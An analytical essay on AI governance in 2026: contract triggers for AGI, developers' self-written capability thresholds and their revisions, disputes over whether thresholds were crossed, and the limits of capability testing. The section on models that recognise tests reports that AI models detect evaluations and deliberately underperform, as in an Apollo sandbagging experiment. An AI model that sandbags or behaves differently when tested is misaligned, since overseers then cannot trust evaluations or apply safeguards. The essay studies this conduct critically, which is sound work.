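In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, saying it would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion later. According to an earlier press report carried by The Standard, the later payment would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. The news agency behind The Standard's story could not verify that report.

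The deal's filings confirm the second condition but not the first. According to GeekWire, Amazon must invest the $35 billion after either a listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". The public version of the filing redacts the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, after which Amazon has five business days to pay. If neither event happens by the end of 2028, the obligation lapses.

On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a signal that the hidden event is not AGI, but the remark is weaker evidence than that. Microsoft's rights would have stopped at AGI, whereas Amazon's payment would start then, so Altman's statement could be true even if the deal pays OpenAI $35 billion for reaching AGI.

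If the hidden event is AGI, OpenAI has a stronger incentive to declare it than it had under the Microsoft agreement. Declaring AGI under that agreement would have saved OpenAI a fifth of its revenue, or about $4 billion a year based on 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion. Amazon's single payment would equal nearly nine years of those savings, so the wording of the hidden definition and the choice of judge would matter more.

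The listing gives OpenAI another way to get the money, and anyone can check whether the company has publicly filed for one without having to define intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. The payment falls due four weeks after OpenAI notifies Amazon of such a filing or five business days after the filing's public version appears, whichever is later.

### Why the clause disappeared

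One explanation is that the trigger was too vague for the amount of money that had come to depend on it. Reuters made this case before the April terms, comparing the clause with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive payments but lose money if a disaster happens. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. The market has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a set date. There is no comparable measurement or regulator to establish whether AGI has been achieved.

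OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public made the problem more urgent. Investors valuing the company have to estimate its payments to Microsoft, and "20% of revenue until a panel recognises AGI" is hard to model. The April terms are much easier because they cap the payments. GeekWire cites a press report that the cap is $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, and ignoring any earlier payments that count towards the cap, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion in revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) expects this around 2028. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation assumes that the company will cover its own spending before its infrastructure bills peak, and PitchBook calculates that it could not do so without the cap.

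The other explanation is that commercial interests had changed. The definition was just as vague in 2019, and both companies lived with it for almost seven years. They reaffirmed it in February 2026, then dropped it in April. But OpenAI now had a deal with Amazon, which Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing, according to Directions on Microsoft, though it took no legal action. OpenAI wanted to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and the April terms allowed this. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. According to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026), Microsoft had also begun to pursue superintelligence on its own, so it depended less on OpenAI's future models.

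On this view, the clause was part of a larger trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a cap, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI. The clause's vagueness may have been useful while it lasted, because it let OpenAI tell its supporters that AGI would belong to humanity and let Microsoft assume that AGI would never arrive.

Changing interests explain the timing better, but not why the companies replaced the trigger with a date and a cap. They could have written a clearer test for AGI, or kept an AGI clause with milder consequences, as they had in October. They chose conditions that an accountant can check, which suggests that neither side trusted any available definition of AGI to decide payments that large. The cap also gives OpenAI much of what it could have gained from the clause, because it limits the total OpenAI has to pay.

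Amazon's undisclosed definition of the "Mandatory Funding Event" could change this assessment. If the event is AGI, defined as loosely as in the charter, then OpenAI accepted a vague $35 billion trigger two months before it removed the one in its contract with Microsoft. It would then be hard to argue that the companies had learned to avoid vague triggers, and the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

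## Dangerous-capability thresholds written by developers

An AI developer can change its safety framework without any outsider's agreement, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the AGI clause in their contract. The developer writes the threshold, tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite it afterwards. Because these are restriction thresholds, the developer usually gains by finding that its model has not crossed them.

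### One threshold from each framework

The most disputed threshold of 2026, for AI that automates AI research, comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, they would instead multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

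OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. A model reaches it by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the first cyber level if it helped attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

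| | Anthropic: AI research | OpenAI: cyberattack | Google DeepMind: cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The company's own past progress without much help from AI | None | Implicitly, the world without the model |
| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Google DeepMind |
| Consequence | Security projects, closer monitoring of AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Stronger security and a safety review before launch |

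The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold all work for the company that developed it. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework added a section on governance, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Anthropic requires an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the company has redacted its public risk report so heavily that readers can't assess the conclusions. The reviewers can criticise the company's decision but not reverse it.

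### What the companies have changed

Anthropic publishes its old versions and a dated note on each change, which makes its revisions the easiest to follow. The table lists the main changes to thresholds and duties at all three companies.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Was a model near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | An early ability to replicate autonomously leads to more tests, and no longer to stronger safeguards | Ability at that level did not warrant the safeguards | Not by Anthropic's account |
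| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; a ban on releasing models above "medium" risk ends; a competitor clause appears | A sharper focus on severe harms | Yes; o3, released the next day, was close to the High level for biology |
| May 2025, Anthropic | A security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they barely affect the risk | Yes; eight days later Claude Opus 4 became the first model under that standard |
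| September 2025, Google DeepMind | The first cyber level changes from a tenfold cut in attackers' costs to added harm at severe scale | To single out critical threats | Yes; Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early warning for it |
| February 2026, Anthropic | A promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards gives way to company plans and industry-wide recommendations | One company can't keep the whole industry safe | Yes; Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out the research threshold |
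| April 2026, Anthropic | The research threshold refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Yes, the same threshold |
| May 2026, Anthropic | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | A better match with the threat | Unclear |
| July 2026, Anthropic | The research threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady | The aim is to detect runaway acceleration | Yes; models may have crossed it by 15 July |

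Some revisions added duties. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a second kind of threshold, in certain areas. The same month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

The first criterion for an honest revision is that the new wording came before the result, and most of the changes in the table do badly on it. This is fairly weak evidence against them, since these companies release a model every few months and one is nearly always close to some threshold. Most of the changes also benefited the company that made them.

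The most important example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In the new version, Anthropic promises to carry out its own plans but says it "cannot commit" to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own. Unlike the quantum computing companies, which changed what counted as passing, Anthropic mainly changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Comparing only the thresholds would therefore miss most of the difference.

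Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold, while warning that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It justified the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but competitors also existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". By the test, the change was strategic, though Anthropic explained it openly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to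 weaken their own policies.

The July 2026 change is harder to classify. Suppose other sources of progress dried up, so that progress would halve without AI, but AI research tools doubled it again. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall rate would be unchanged, so the threshold would not be met under the July wording. Anthropic argues that the trend would probably continue in that case and not speed up. But a company that depended on AI for half its progress might still be losing its ability to supervise the work, which is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to detect. The change also made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a week before the date on which outside reviewers think Anthropic's models may have reached it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met under the narrower wording four months later, which it would probably not have done if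 its only aim had been to avoid the threshold.

Developers generally justify revising their frameworks by saying that they wrote the first ones before anyone knew much about the risks. Anthropic found that fixed tests went out of date quickly and that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. Its new policy doubled the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic loosened the rule just after breaking it. Anthropic itself disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

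In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way round it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then. This would sometimes waste effort on a harmless model, but a threshold offers little protection against a company's mistakes if the company makes exceptions whenever it feels sure.

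### Vague quantities

Many thresholds depend on *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the policy gives no number for "significantly".

A numerical threshold would still be open to interpretation unless the policy also specified what to measure. Suppose a novice has to succeed at all five steps of a dangerous project, with a 50% chance at each step without AI and a 70% chance with it. AI then raises the chance of completing the project from 0.5⁵, or about 3%, to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. From the same experiment, the developer can report that AI makes people 1.4 times as successful at each step, while a critic can report that it makes them more than five times as likely to finish.

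Anthropic's threshold for *novel* weapons shows that a developer can be much more specific. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, a "small number" might be hundreds, and the weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The equivalent threshold in March 2025 referred to AI that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes. The new threshold is much clearer and probably harder to meet, because a model can help a specialist a great deal without being able to replace one.

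OpenAI concluded that Astra met its threshold, although the threshold's vague wording left room to argue otherwise. OpenAI's published evidence describes Astra breaking out of one hardened browser and taking full control of one hardened operating system. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws and, when tested on newer flaws, found and exploited two that nobody had known about. OpenAI could have argued that this did not amount to the "many" critical systems specified in the threshold.

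The condition for release was even vaguer. OpenAI released Astra because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitoring, but it didn't state in its announcement what refusal rate would have been too low. A company can therefore accept that its model is dangerous and still decide for itself when the danger is small enough to release it.

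### Comparisons with what is already available

A *marginal risk* comparison measures how much danger a model adds to what other models already allow. The policy quoted earlier relies on this comparison, since it covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. The comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable one for free.

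However, the standard can weaken over several releases even if nobody changes its wording. Suppose 2% of amateur attackers succeed without AI, and every company restricts any model that raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points over the best model already available. Four companies, one after another, release models that raise the rate to 9%, 16%, 23% and 30%. Each model adds only seven points, so none is restricted, but attackers now succeed 15 times as often as they did without AI.

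A fixed baseline prevents this. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. If the companies in the example had kept the original 2% as their baseline, the second model would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's research threshold also has a fixed baseline: progress before AI contributed much.

Anthropic still allows itself to argue from marginal risk when deciding whether to proceed, but with conditions. Its risk reports must discuss the absolute risk. If the company judges that risk to be high across the industry and relies on a marginal comparison, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.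 These conditions make the argument visible but don't cap the total risk.

The comparison also depends on what counts as available. A rival's model that refuses most dangerous requests gives attackers less help than the same model without safeguards. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. A framework that compares only capabilities would treat all these models as equivalent.

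### When a competitor goes first

Suppose a robot maker has to keep an attendant beside every robot, but may remove the attendants once a rival's robots are working unattended nearby. The company's robots would be as dangerous as before, but its duty would now depend on its least careful competitor.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to a competitor's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

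These conditions stop a company from using the clause to copy a rival without saying so. The last one also limits a race to the bottom, since OpenAI may not lower its safeguards to its rival's level. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the added risk is meaningful, and it has a stake in both judgments. It did not rely on the clause to justify releasing Astra.

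Anthropic's competitor commitments work the other way, and increase its duties in certain circumstances:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
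- If one competitor adopts a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither of the duties to delay applies in the most worrying case, when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong protections. Both duties also require strong evidence about rivals that keep their plans secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

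### Disputed crossings

The best-documented dispute concerns Anthropic's research threshold. In February 2026, the company argued in its risk report that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with an updated review.

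In August Anthropic reported that AI was making its progress significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

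The public sentence was accurate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On that evidence, nobody could safely conclude whether the threshold had been crossed.

Experts who saw the evidence did not fully agree either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded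 from the public material in November that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a threshold about dangerous acceleration, but a company would also say this to protect its trade secrets.

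Anthropic then changed its position in documents for a planned share sale, three versions of which Zinner compares. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

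Anthropic's declaration is evidence of good faith, because the policy allows a finding based on expectation and Anthropic used that provision against itself. The setting may also have influenced the decision, since securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, so the declaration had some of the benefits of a reward milestone.

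Its consequences are still unclear. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was not certain. That statement and the filing can both be true, since the statement concerns a model and the filing concerns a trend. But the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted report when a *model* crosses the threshold, and the competitor commitments also refer to models. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without triggering either duty. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

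The disputes about OpenAI are more about who assesses its models than what the assessments conclude. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. The question matters because OpenAI was assessing Astra within weeks of the reported change. Crossing the Critical threshold, the highest in OpenAI's framework, delayed Astra by weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the finding.

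### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer could violate or rewrite its framework with little legal risk. Two American states and the European Union now regulate these frameworks.

| | Defining thresholds | Publishing changes | Keeping to the framework | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk | Any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Required, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
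| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | Required, with higher fines for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Measurable levels based on capability, at least one of them not yet reached | A dated record of changes and reasons goes to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Signatories commit to it as a way of complying with the AI Act | Voluntary; under the Act, the Commission's power to fine dates from August 2026 |

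None of these rules defines how dangerous a model must be before the safeguards apply. In California, a developer can raise its own threshold, publish a justification and then comply with the new version. The law makes such changes public and penalises a developer for not following its current framework, but the developer still chooses what the framework says. The EU code goes further by requiring developers to set measurable levels and show the full framework to a regulator, who can object to a weak one.

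Developers also keep their legal documents separate from their better-known policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. A company may therefore be freer to change the threshold the public knows about than the one in its legal document.

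SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this prohibition may cover both kinds of document. But an accurate statement can still give the wrong impression, as could happen if a developer described an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2". No court appears to have ruled on how the prohibition applies to such a statement.

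## Showing that a capability is absent

A developer can stay below a restriction threshold, without rewording it, by running tests that fail to bring out its model's ability. Suppose a county requires an attendant beside any robot that can work a field unsupervised. If the robot weeds a whole field alone even once, it has the ability, but if it gets stuck in all four trials, it may be unable to do the job or may only need different wheels or a fifth trial.

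Tests of AI have the same asymmetry. One success proves that a model has an ability, once the tester has ruled out lucky guesses and memorised answers, but a failure shows only that this test didn't bring the ability out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't say how the ability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

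The asymmetry favours a developer facing a restriction threshold, because a model is usually treated as harmless until someone shows otherwise. The developer can avoid the restrictions without cheating if it stops looking for the capability. Poor testing also saves it money on both the tests and the safeguards.

### Choices that lower a score

Each choice in the table lowers a measured score, and each has an honest justification. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether the developer made the choice for that reason or to lower the score.

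| Choice | Version that gives a low score | Honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Ordinary prompts and no further training | Most customers use the model this way |
| Attempts | One try per task | Customers want the right answer first time |
| Tools | No internet access or specialist software | The tester wants to isolate the model's own ability |
| Compute | A low limit on how long the model may work | Long runs are expensive |
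| Pass mark | Only a complete, unaided attack counts | Half an attack may do no harm |
| Model version | An early copy, or one that refuses dangerous requests | Testing has to start before training ends, and customers will get the version that refuses |

The version of the model tested matters because a model that can do dangerous tasks but refuses them all scores zero. If somebody later removes the refusals through further training, the ability will still be there.

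If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. But if the success rate is 1%, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester's result also applies only to the prompts and tools used in the test.

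### How much elicitation adds

A *scaffold* is software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with little elicitation (effort to draw out a model's abilities) and 62.2% with a lot. If a rule had taken effect at 50%, whether it applied would have depended on the tester's effort.

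That evidence comes from one benchmark and one model, which is now old. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* set out to test whether the choice of scaffold matters less for more capable models. If it does, the problem might fade. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest otherwise, since a different adapter raised the result of a leading 2026 model by 37 points.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined how models perform when they can use more computation on a task. The researchers gave models larger budgets of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), condensed the earlier parts of long sessions, and let models submit answers repeatedly. They used one simple scaffold, without more elaborate search strategies, so they call their results a "conservative lower bound" on what extra computation can achieve.

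The extra computation made little difference to scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the automated judge may no longer have been able to tell good answers from better ones, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, but a developer that wanted to show its model lacked dangerous medical knowledge would naturally prefer the first.

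Weak testing is common even among people who gain nothing from a low score. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the *Frontier Lag* audit of 4,766 papers found that the median paper lagged 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, estimates that the frontier rises 16.6 points a year, so the lag is about eight months. Some of the lag comes from slow publication and limited access to the newest models rather than from a lack of effort.

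A developer should try at least as hard to elicit a capability as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy 75% on this point. The company had promised to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it worried about, and listed methods such as further training and teams of cooperating models. The graders also wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers have, and how much computation it spent on the further training. Without such figures, readers can't tell a thorough search from a brief one. Attackers also have more time, because a developer may test for a few weeks before release while users can keep looking for years.

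### Models that recognise tests

A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On the scale used in the HSBC trial, where guessing scores 0.5, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have since improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested.

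Researchers have also seen models underperform on tests on purpose. In an experiment that Apollo Research published in 2024, models took an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the ability. Several scored markedly lower than they did without that warning. The researchers deliberately gave the models a reason to underperform, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

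Three hundred failures suggest a low success rate only if each attempt is an independent chance to succeed. If a model holds back whenever it recognises the test, all 300 failures have the same cause, and another 300 would add no evidence. An honest developer could therefore report that an ability is absent when the model has it. Further training on the task is a better check because it rewards the model for succeeding, but a failure after such training still only shows that the model failed in one particular set-up. Successes are still good evidence, because a model can't fake an ability in a well-designed test.

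### When models pass the tests

Developers usually show that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold by using a test that is easier than the threshold. For example, a robot that can't cross an empty field can't weed a planted one. Once the robot can cross the empty field, the developer loses that evidence, but the robot still may not be able to weed. A test that models nearly always pass is *saturated*, and it can't distinguish a model just above the test's level from one far above it.

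METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 as a result. A developer could quote the bottom of that range to argue that its model is safe, and a critic could quote the top to argue that it isn't.

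METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would take about seven months to catch up with tasks four times as long as the best can manage today. Longer tasks are also slow to build, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one or estimate how long they would need.

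METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are some evidence that models still lack abilities that fully automated research would need. They are softer evidence than a failed coding test because they depend on the scorers' opinions, and the same caveat about elicitation applies.

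Developers under pressure to reach a decision have also relied on opinion. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. These people use the model for real research every day, so they may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But the company chooses whom to ask and how to word the question, and staff may own shares whose value depends on the next release. Outsiders also can't rerun the survey, as they could a benchmark.

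Outside experts have fewer conflicts of interest, but they face the same ambiguous evidence. After its investigation inside Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the missing material, so readers know where the gaps are. When evidence is this ambiguous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can carry on if a model counts as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, but safeguards follow if the developer has to show that the model is below it.

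### Training compute as a trigger

Regulators can avoid elicitation by choosing a trigger that doesn't depend on a model's test performance. The most common one is the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this before training begins, and a model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose.

However, computation has become a poorer guide to ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that many governments' plans relied on the assumption that larger *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, makes models more capable. Companies were already turning to methods that let a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds ability without adding training.

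On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his argument that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models because many recent gains came from better algorithms. These operation counts include training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the company's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

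When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. If he is right, the recommendation goes against Anthropic's short-term interest.

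David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and help well-funded laboratories. He points out that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that the gap is often much smaller. His worry about costs is still reasonable, but its force depends on what the law requires of a company that crosses the threshold, since running tests costs far less than delaying a release.

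A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Suppose efficiency triples every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same models.

### Perplexity as a trigger

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as the measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

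Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 50% and the second 12.5%. Its perplexity is then 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The quantity inside exp( ), including the minus sign, is the *loss*, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

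Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Measuring perplexity requires no scaffold or repeated attempts, and testers can do it before the model has learned to follow instructions. Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if the amount of compute stays the same. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in reactions collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

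The proposal lacks most of what a milestone needs. It includes a score, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own curve and raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that a loss limit does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which Anthropic scored with its own version of the ECI.

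| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, or about 16 months of progress at Epoch's rate. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they are almost three years apart.

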